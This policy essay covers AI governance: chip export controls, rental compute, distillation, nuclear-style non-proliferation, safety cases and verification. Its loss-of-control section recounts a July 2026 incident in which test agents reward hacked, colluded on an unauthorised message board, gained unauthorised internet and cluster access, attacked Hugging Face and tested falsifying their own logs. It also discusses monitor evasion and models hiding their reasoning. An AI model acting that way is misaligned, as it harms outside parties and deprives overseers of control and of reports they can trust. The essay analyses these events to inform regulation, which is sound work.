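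Trade statistics offer a partial check. Juniewicz compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025 in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At roughly $34,000 a chip, the average price in the Megaspeed case below, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips. That is plausible for one of several routes, although customs records can disagree for innocent reasons. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, trade data and company data, and found that restricted chips were probably also reaching China through university purchases.

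Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, shows how hard it is to establish the facts even about a single buyer. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

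On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to its Entity List. American suppliers now need a licence to sell them anything under US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" of diversion, though the department did not allege that any had happened.

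The listing came late. Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department, and that the listing had stalled for months. Officials acted after leaks revealed a relationship between Jensen Huang and a Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned over it. Nvidia had also been both seller and auditor, which gave it a commercial reason to find nothing wrong. Under an international agreement, independent inspectors would have to do the auditing.

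Inspectors could also look for implausible purchases. Grunewald describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in an alleged smuggling operation. The servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total.

### Checking where a chip is

The proposed US Chip Security Act would require *location verification* for exported AI chips. The most promising method measures how long a signal takes to travel from the chip to a trusted server and back.

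Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, because the signal has to travel both ways. That rules out mainland China. An operator can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make the signal travel faster. A slow or missing answer proves little, since the network may be busy or the operator may have disconnected the chip for good reasons, but inspectors can use it to decide where to look.

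CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, judges that only this method and physical inspections are accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than this method did. CSET recommends combining the two and having a trusted third party run the servers. It concludes that the system would be affordable and would raise smugglers' costs, but that its significant shortcomings have received too little attention. A location check also can't show who is using a chip. Most of Megaspeed's business could have passed one, because its customers didn't need the chips to be in China.

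### Renting chips in another country

Megaspeed installed Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. The practice has grown quickly. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, citing the South China Morning Post, Chinese companies' remote access amounts to about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. One million is more than half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

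Grunewald believes smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. That fits Rhodium Group's projection that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, since halving China's compute would also double the lead.

On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to restrict the renting of advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Those already serving them have 90 days to obtain one or face future export restrictions. Officials will decide applications case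 by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless an American company owns the buyer. The department sees a high risk of diversion in these countries. It may impose import restrictions or other penalties on countries that tolerate evasion.

According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" begins at 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800 with 16-bit arithmetic, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, in one data centre or in several that work as a unit.

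At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s need 38 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about six months to match the training run for Qwen3-235B. The rule therefore allows experiments and modest training runs, but a company that wants to compete at the frontier needs a licence or has to hide what it is doing. It could rent through a company with unclear ownership, or rent several hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. Splitting the chips across sites would work better for serving customers than for one large training run, because the chips in a run have to exchange data constantly.

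Checking a chip's location does not show who is using it, so an international agreement to stop outside states from renting chips would need customer records from every cloud company, including those in countries that had not joined. The American government can demand such records abroad because it controls the supply of chips, but it would lose that power over any data centre that could buy enough Chinese chips.

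### Obtaining a finished model

A non-party with few chips may still obtain a model someone else trained. It can download published weights regardless of export rules, or try to steal private weights while developers are years away from SL5.

Limiting a state's access to chips remains useful even after it steals a model. The state can run the model on a few chips, but it needs many more to give it to a whole army or to run thousands of copies as researchers. It also needs a large cluster to improve the model or train a successor. With few chips, it therefore gets only limited use of one generation of the technology, which may be enough for a cyberattack but not to keep up with the leading developers.

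Export law can also apply to models directly, though American policy on this has been inconsistent. The AI Diffusion Rule created a control on exporting certain model weights, but it never took effect in practice, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule removes it. Yet on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A government can evidently move very quickly to stop a company on its own territory from offering a hosted model, but it has no such power over a foreign developer or over weights that are already public.

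A developer can distill a rival's model by questioning the hosted version and training on its answers, so distillation requires neither theft nor publication of the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges.

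If each answer had 1,000 tokens, that would come to 16 billion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 22 billion active parameters would need

6 × 22 billion × 16 billion ≈ 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

to learn from all of them. That is less than a two-thousandth of the compute that Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, and the 760 H100s that a data centre may rent out without a licence could do it in about two hours. The developer still has to train a good model first, but limits on chips hardly affect this last step.

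The company that hosts the original model is in the best position to stop distillation. It has to check customers' identities and, because each question may be harmless by itself, look for groups of accounts that send similar questions. It can also withhold the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation, alongside export controls, among the pressures that may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If one large developer tolerated distillation, its rivals' efforts would achieve much less, so an agreement would have to impose the same duties on all large developers.

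### Chips in return for regulation

American controls rely mostly on threats and refusals. Belfield's *Secure Chips Agreement* would also offer states access to advanced chips in return for regulating frontier AI properly. A new International AI Agency would certify the states that do so, and only those states could import the chips. Belfield models the agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return receive help with civil nuclear energy.

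To earn a certificate, a state would need domestic rules for its developers. These might require a company to notify the government before a frontier training run, secure its weights, report its data centre use and share safety test results. Belfield would build the agreement in stages. Manufacturers would first give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. Inspectors would then track chips between owners and carry out random audits. Later, chips might have built-in security features, and the agreement would support the agency's wider monitoring.

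Such a bargain should appeal most to a country that wants AI but can't make chips. It gets a dependable supply in exchange for rules that barely restrict it, because few companies on its territory train frontier models. China has less to gain, since it has its own chipmakers and already obtains American chips by other means. If China stayed outside and began exporting Huawei's chips, other countries could refuse the bargain too. The agreement would be much stronger with China in it, because nearly every country that can make advanced chips would then be a member.

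Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring more compute, and accepts that the case weakens if algorithms improve a great deal or developers learn to train across distant sites. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a country with a fixed stock of chips could, after two years, train a model that would originally have needed nine times as many chips. Denial then delays a non-party without stopping it, and the certificate becomes less valuable each year to a country that only wants to reach today's frontier.

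The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is stricter towards outsiders. Its members could trade AI chips with one another under supervision, but would normally refuse to sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. A country could regain access by joining, which would mean accepting the ban on large training runs. Because members would have to give up frontier development, rather than regulate it as Belfield proposes, a country would have more to gain by staying outside, so the draft needs a more complete blockade.

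### The nuclear precedent

Emery‑Xu and colleagues find that non-proliferation is the only international option for governing military technology with a strong historical record. They know of no clear case in which major powers limited their own development of a powerful weapon without a substitute. When states banned biological weapons in 1972, for example, the leading powers already had nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union broke the ban anyway. Major powers have been far more willing to stop others from acquiring weapons they already have.

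Emery‑Xu and colleagues call their version of nonproliferation "NPT+". A few leading states keep the technology, stop it from spreading, agree on norms for using it, and compensate the countries that go without it. Such a regime suits powerful states because it preserves their advantage. It doesn't always need the consent of those it affects, as American chip controls show. Monitoring is also less intrusive, because tracking goods across borders requires less access than watching what a country does at home. Cheating matters less too, because the tenth country to acquire a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first did.

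Regimes that control the export of a technology can decay in several ways, and the history of chip controls fits this account well. Companies that want to sell the technology push for weaker rules, as Nvidia did when it spent years lobbying to sell more chips to China. Powerful states may also overlook violations by their friends or lose interest in enforcement. Even when states try to enforce the rules, monitoring can fail, as it did when South Africa built nuclear weapons undetected. Success can also weaken a regime, because the restrictions seem less necessary once the threat recedes. After the Cold War, Western governments replaced their strict controls on exports to communist countries with the looser Wassenaar Arrangement.

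AI may be a harder case than nuclear weapons because billions of people use it on ordinary devices, while uranium is handled by specialists. Excluded countries will tolerate the restrictions only if they can get the technology's benefits without its dangerous parts. Inspectors can tell a nuclear power station from a bomb programme reasonably well. But Emery‑Xu and colleagues think that if the chips that support a modern economy can also run advanced AI, a regime restricting them might be impossible to build.

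One proposal is to offer non-members access to hosted models as compensation. A hospital in an excluded country could then use a frontier model without holding its weights. But the country's developers could also distil the model, so the host would have to scrutinize heavy users while still providing generous access.

Much also depends on whether the incentive to build more dangerous systems levels off. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could both survive a first strike and retaliate, additional warheads were worth little to them, and they could agree to reduce their numbers. The same could happen with AI if developers learn to make powerful systems safe and gain little from building riskier ones. Limiting the technology to a few countries could then be enough. If each more powerful system still offers an advantage worth gambling for, limiting access will reduce the number of countries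 that gamble, but Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect one of them to lose eventually.

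## What must be regulated to prevent loss of control?

Loss of control can begin before a model's release, so rules that apply only at release may come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

### Training and internal use

The danger can begin during training. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if a model learns to deceive its developers, it will probably do so during training, when developers also find its abilities and tendencies hardest to measure.

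Loss of control can also begin during *internal deployment*, when a company makes a system available only to its own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why the same model may be riskier inside the company than outside. Customers get a version that refuses some requests and can't access the company's servers. Staff often use versions that comply with any request, and may let those versions read the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

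*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control for this setting as a state in which a company's staff can no longer reliably constrain, check, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to the company's systems in time to prevent serious harm.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026 that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain in tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want their companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't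 make it safe," and added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Mills's sources are anonymous and the companies have not published the tests, so outsiders can't judge how serious the problem is. But rules on release have a weakness, because a company that can't meet the standard for selling a model could still use it internally, with fewer safeguards and more access.

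### The July 2026 incident

The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of *agents*, copies of a model that carry out tasks autonomously, and each was supposed to work alone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, although OpenAI had switched off its cyber filters for the test.

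Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They soon had the answers, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

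The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group, and METR found that they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly took part.

The behaviour had started during training. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and another gained unauthorised internet access on 26 May. OpenAI later found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them. Researchers use the term *reward hacking* when a model learns to earn its reward in a way its developers did not intend.

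An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorised internet access. That day, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

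OpenAI then stopped the test runs and locked away the research model's weights, so it had not permanently lost control. It called the incident a "warning shot". In August, Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold.

### Which rules would have covered it

A safety test before public release would not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Rules on customers and filters would not have applied either, because the users were OpenAI's own researchers. Yet OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails on the company's public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Requiring the company to monitor internal use equally well could therefore have helped a great deal.

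Security standards for model weights are meant to prevent theft, but these agents were running on computers where OpenAI had put them. A chip quota might have reduced the number of agents without changing what they did.

A training-compute cap would have worked only if it was very strict. OpenAI says the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a cap low enough to prevent the research model would probably also have prevented Sol, which the public was already using. The research model differed in its training. According to the technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained it to improve persistence and collaboration between agents.

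That leaves the developer's conduct. An agreement could require the developer to isolate its tests, monitor its agents, pass warnings to someone who can stop the work, and report serious incidents. Some laws have begun to require such measures. Kwon and Casper compared two state laws, the EU's rules, and a bill in the US Congress as they stood in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main weakness |
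|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Requires detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Relies on the company's own summaries, with no independent check |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Same reliance on summaries |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | Enforcement begins only with external release | Purely internal systems give regulators no sign that they exist |

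Even where a law covers internal use, a system's certificate may be out of date within two months, because companies change internal systems continuously, without the version numbers and launch dates that products have.

### Stopping before the dangerous run

Scher and colleagues would stop developers from training dangerous systems at all. They argue that no one can reliably predict how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities. Setting the limit too low would deprive people of some useful products, but the result of setting it too high may be irreversible. The draft treaty therefore sets a low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025.

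They also argue that stopping early is easier. Before a dangerous model exists, governments only have to watch training. Afterwards, they also have to control how everyone who has the model runs it, which requires more intrusive checks.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after researchers in *alignment*, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have spent years solving such problems. They doubt that AI systems could shorten the wait by doing the research, since early systems may be unable to solve the problem or be misaligned.

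The obvious objection is that a count of operations does not measure alignment, and a large model may be more obedient than a small one. OpenAI trained its research model and GPT-5.6 Sol at similar scale but for different purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that no research supports the idea that models above 10²⁶ FLOP, a threshold in a failed California bill from 2024, are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe.

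A defender of the compute cap can argue that, because nobody can measure alignment well, the cap limits ability instead. A badly aligned model that can't do much is a nuisance, and only a capable one could resist being shut down. The cap's success then depends on how well compute predicts ability, and compute becomes a worse predictor as algorithms improve.

Timing is a more serious problem for Scher and colleagues' position. They published the draft in 2025, when they could still hope to act before anyone had trained a dangerous system. If the November 2026 accounts are accurate, companies would still have some models that are already hard to contain, even under a ban on new training runs. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the agreement would then have to control how developers run those models as well as what they train. The July agents, after all, did their damage after training, while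 OpenAI was testing them.

### How a safety case works

If governments allow powerful models, they could require each developer to show that it can keep its models under control. Other industries do this with a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. The operator starts the safety case early in development and keeps it up to date until the system is retired.

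Scher and Thiergart describe four arguments an AI developer might use to claim that a model is safe. *Inability* means the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. *Control* means the model might be capable of causing a catastrophe, but the safeguards around it would prevent one. *Trustworthiness* means the model could cause a catastrophe but will behave well. *Deference* means that AI advisers already shown to be trustworthy say the model is safe.

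Suppose a company wants a new model to write and test code on its internal systems for three months. Its central claim is that the model won't escape control and cause a catastrophe during that time. The company first lists ways this could happen, such as the model attacking outside computers or sabotaging the training of its successor. Tests show that the model is good enough at hacking to attack outside computers, so the company can't argue that it lacks the ability. The company also has no reliable test of the model's motives, so it can't argue that the model is trustworthy. It therefore has to argue that its control measures would stop the model.

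The company says that the agents can't reach the internet or each other, that a second AI system monitors every action, and that staff can stop everything within minutes. To support this, it instructs the model to attempt 1,000 forbidden actions. The monitor catches 990 of them and misses 10, or 1%.

Suppose a successful escape takes three forbidden actions. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance of missing all three is

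0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or one in a million. In 10,000 attempts, the company should expect 0.01 successful escapes. But if the three actions fool the monitor for the same reason, the chance could be close to 1%, and the company should expect about 100. The argument therefore depends on whether the mistakes are independent, which the test didn't measure. The July agents shared their discoveries, so an assessor would have good reason to doubt it.

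The safety case should also list what would prove it wrong. For instance, if one agent contacts another, the company must stop the work until it understands why. The table applies this imaginary safety case to the July incident.

| What the company claims | What an assessor would need to see | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't contact each other | Records of connections between test runs, and attempts by outside experts to break the isolation | An agent left a message for others on 12 May |
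| Agents can't reach the internet | Network records that the agents can't alter | An agent gained access on 26 May |
| A monitor detects forbidden actions | Proof that it is running, and how often it misses | OpenAI did not use the full safeguards of its public products |
| Staff will stop the work in time | Past warnings, who received them and who can order a stop | A team saw signs in late May, but the test runs continued until 19 July |

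By the end of May, two of these claims were false. An assessor who knew that could have demanded a stop without estimating how likely a catastrophe was. This seems to be what makes safety cases most useful in an agreement, because rival governments are more likely to agree on whether a test was isolated than on how dangerous a model is.

In an international version suggested by Scher and Thiergart, a developer would submit its plans for training, testing and monitoring, and an international body would approve or reject them. Approval would cover only the stated use, so a model approved for internal coding could not be used to run a pharmaceutical company. Inspectors could repeat parts of the training to check that the developer had followed its plan. If the developer kept the weights in a few secure data centres, inspectors could also check that the monitors were running wherever the model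 was. Until the technology for making these checks without revealing secrets matures, inspectors would probably have to read the code themselves.

### What assessors can find out

METR's investigation gives some idea of the access involved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and the contents of the main message board, and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. There was so much material that they used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model often made mistakes, and that they could not rule out deception because copies of it had taken part in the attack.

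Agents had also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. METR found small tests of this in about 7% of the records. It found no sign of larger falsification, but successful falsification might be hard to detect. Assessors would therefore need records stored where the agents can't reach them.

They would also need to investigate more than METR could. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions, and METR could not run the research model. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to answer such questions and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

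OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report says so. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should force companies to admit outside investigators after a sufficiently serious incident. An agreement could include such a power, and could also place assessors inside companies before any incident occurs.

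### A limit of 1% a month

The AI Futures Project would go further and have assessors estimate the risk itself. Several independent organisations would get the same access to each frontier company as its employees, and each would estimate the chance that the company causes an existential catastrophe over a coming period. The government would take a weighted average of these estimates, and a company above the limit would have to reduce its risk.

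The project's illustrative limit is 1% per company per month. It imagines that, without regulation, AI would take 18 months to progress from automating all coding to surpassing top experts at nearly every mental task, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. If each carries an independent 1% risk, the total is

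1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 0.42, or 42%.

The project calls this limit of 1% a month enormously high. It is about 14,000 times the US aviation regulator's limit, which is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The limit is also too high for a long agreement. If three companies each continued to run a 1% risk a month for ten years, the total risk would reach 97%. To keep the total below 10%, each would have to stay under about 0.03% a month. An international agreement that gains years of extra time would therefore need a much lower limit than a short national slowdown.

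A risk limit has an advantage over a cap on compute or on the AI systems used for research, because it rewards a company for anything that makes its work safer. A company might choose a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdraw a misaligned model instead of just slowing down. It would also have a reason to prepare for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected.

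But nobody can measure a 1% chance of something that has never happened. One assessor might say 0.3% and another 5%, with no past catastrophes to show who was right. They would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The project considers defining it as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's own data centre, but admits that this is still vague.

Assessors would also face pressure. Companies would try to persuade them that their models were safe, and a government could use a subjective estimate to punish a company it disliked. METR acknowledges a milder form of this pressure in its own work. It needs good relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says these concerns affected some judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

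Researchers are trying to make the estimates less subjective. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the risk into misaligned motives, the ability to cause harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and measures 13 aspects of these. Such scores would give assessors a common starting point, but someone would still have to turn them into a probability. A model could also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. In July, the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, but Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it.

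The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a poor version of risk assessment might displace rules that are harder to manipulate. It would start with simpler limits and introduce risk assessment once competent assessors exist. An international agreement might last long enough for assessors to gain experience.

Scher and colleagues would reply that no regulator or international body knows how to align advanced AI, so experience with paperwork won't help. If they are right, honest assessors would have to reject every safety case for a sufficiently powerful model, and the system would amount to a halt. The main difference between the two approaches is that a cap requires governments to decide in advance which training runs are too large, while safety cases let developers continue if they can show that a particular system is under control. The danger with safety cases is that assessors accept weak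 evidence because rejecting it would mean giving up so much.

### Regulating the developer as an entity

An agreement that requires safety cases must specify who has to write them. Many laws use training compute to decide which developers are covered. Maldonado reports in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California, New York and Illinois all define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and the other two states have followed its approach. When the Biden administration first used the compute threshold in 2023, no model had reached it. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will be above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

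Ball and Ramakrishnan would select which developers to regulate directly, for example any that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plan to do so this year. They argue that models change too quickly for a law to describe. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but was almost certainly too small to be covered by that year's California bill. Legislators would also have to decide whether training compute includes the compute used for failed runs, artificial training data or a model's learning after launch. Companies change more slowly, and legislators can more easily track their spending.

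They compare AI with banking and medicines. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators approve each product. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI company is more like a bank, because a fault in one model can spread if the company uses it to train or monitor others. Supervising the whole company also covers things that no rule about a model would cover, such as how the company protects research secrets or guards against sabotage by staff.

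This approach would have covered OpenAI in the July incident whether or not it planned to release the research model, and whatever the model's size. Companies would report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in everything they were training, storing or using, so lawyers would not have to settle what counts as a new model. Rules that applied only once a model showed a dangerous property would give companies a reason not to look for one.

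A spending threshold only identifies which developers the law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the law should require of them, which could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants receive. A law that required only public reports might not have stopped the July agents, since OpenAI's leaders did not themselves understand what was happening.

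Companies could try to avoid the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that few firms could plausibly be at the frontier, so any attempt to do this would be obvious.

New developers are harder to cover. The rule applies to a newcomer that plans to spend $1 billion, but not to one that can build a dangerous system for less. If costs fell threefold each year, matching the rate at which algorithms improve, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years. A spending threshold may therefore continue to cover the leading companies while missing more and more of those that can build systems as dangerous as today's. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but argue that the leaders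 would still need special rules because new kinds of risk will probably appear at the frontier first.

State-run developers are another gap. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote for American law, which can fine a company or make it appoint a chief risk officer. But Scher and Thiergart expect governments to play a major part in the most important future AI projects. A military laboratory may have a secret budget and no shareholders, and the government that should regulate it may also be pressing it to work faster.

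A treaty could define a developer as any organisation, public or private, that controls more than a certain number of AI chips. At the 2025 prices Scher and colleagues give, $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s, which would be harder to hide than the spending itself in a defence budget. The state itself would then have to accept assessors in its laboratories and answer to the other parties for their findings. Governments would probably resist this more strongly than inspections of private companies, because assessors checking whether a military model is under control could also learn its purpose.

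## Are the objects easiest to verify also the ones that matter most?

Inspectors can count chips without learning whether the models that run on them are dangerous. A safety case addresses the danger directly, but assessors have to judge evidence that a company or a military laboratory may not want them to see. Negotiators face some version of this choice between ease of verification and relevance to the risk with most of the objects they could regulate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that even perfect proof that a developer kept to a compute limit would not show that the limit reduces the risk.

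### Seven objects on two scales

The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has measured either quality.

| Regulated object | Ease of verification | Risk relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High for new chips, which come from a few factories. Medium for the millions already sold. | Low to medium. The same chip can recommend videos or train a frontier model. |
| Facilities | High for large data centres, which satellites can see. Low for small ones. | Low to medium. A site's size shows how much computing it could do, not what it does. |
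| Training runs | Medium. Inspectors have to confirm what the chips at known sites did. | Medium. Larger runs tend to produce more capable models, but developers need less compute each year for the same ability. |
| Developers' conduct | Medium for single facts, such as whether a test was isolated. Low for whether the safeguards are good enough. | High, especially for loss of control. |
| Weights | Medium for how well a developer guards the copies it declares. Very low for whether other copies exist. | High, especially for misuse. Anyone with a copy has the whole model. |
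| Research | Low. Much of it needs few chips. | Medium to high. Better methods weaken every limit on compute, though many need large runs to pay off. |
| Capability | Low. Tests are immature, and a model may hide what it can do. | Very high. A model can't cause a harm that is beyond its abilities. |

The objects that are easier to verify are generally less relevant to the risk. Chips and buildings are easy to count because they are physical, but people use them for almost everything. The danger comes from software and knowledge, which take up no space and whose owners have good reasons to keep them secret.

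Some important objects are easy to verify because developers expose them to the public. Monitors can see online that a company has published a model's weights, which matters a great deal for misuse, and they can test what a hosted model refuses. Conversely, small clusters of chips are hard to find, though most of them are harmless.

An object's relevance also depends on the agreement's aim. A chip count is little help in judging whether a developer has its models under control, but it is a fairly good measure of whether a non-party could build a frontier programme.

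### Why states refuse inspectors

Governments have long faced a similar problem with weapons. States seldom limit their arms, even when both sides would save money by doing so, and the usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Inspections could remove that fear, but Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse them because inspectors would also learn things that help an enemy, such as how best to attack a base.

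In their model, one state might arm and its rival wants to monitor it. The rival needs enough access to make it unlikely that cheating would succeed before anyone noticed. The monitored state will accept only limited access, because past some point the rival would learn so much that it might do better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement. The two can agree only if the minimum access the rival needs is no higher than the maximum the monitored state will accept. If inspections revealed only compliance, the monitored state would have no reason to set a maximum, and in the model the two sides would always reach a deal.

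Negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963 show what happens when the two levels don't meet. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted seven on-site inspections a year, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

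A state may refuse inspections even when it has nothing to hide. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, according to Coe and Vaynman, but it kept obstructing inspectors because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow it. The United States could not be sure that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the war in 2003.

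The more damage cheating could do, the more access is needed to verify an agreement. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a country that is skilled in nuclear technology. Limiting it to a hundred warheads requires less monitoring than limiting it to none, because a few secret warheads would change the balance of power much more if the other side had none to begin with. A ban on all frontier training would likewise need closer monitoring than a quota that leaves both sides with plenty of chips.

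How hard an agreement is to verify also depends on what it limits. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires inspections at a few large plants, while a ban on turning that material into weapons could require inspections at many military bases, because the work is quick and small in scale. Counting chips differs from policing research in much the same way.

### Technologies that look civilian

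Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied 24 military technologies to find out which ones states manage to control. They measured *distinguishability*, which is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, and *integration*, which is how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. The more widely a technology is used, the more other secrets an inspector might come across.

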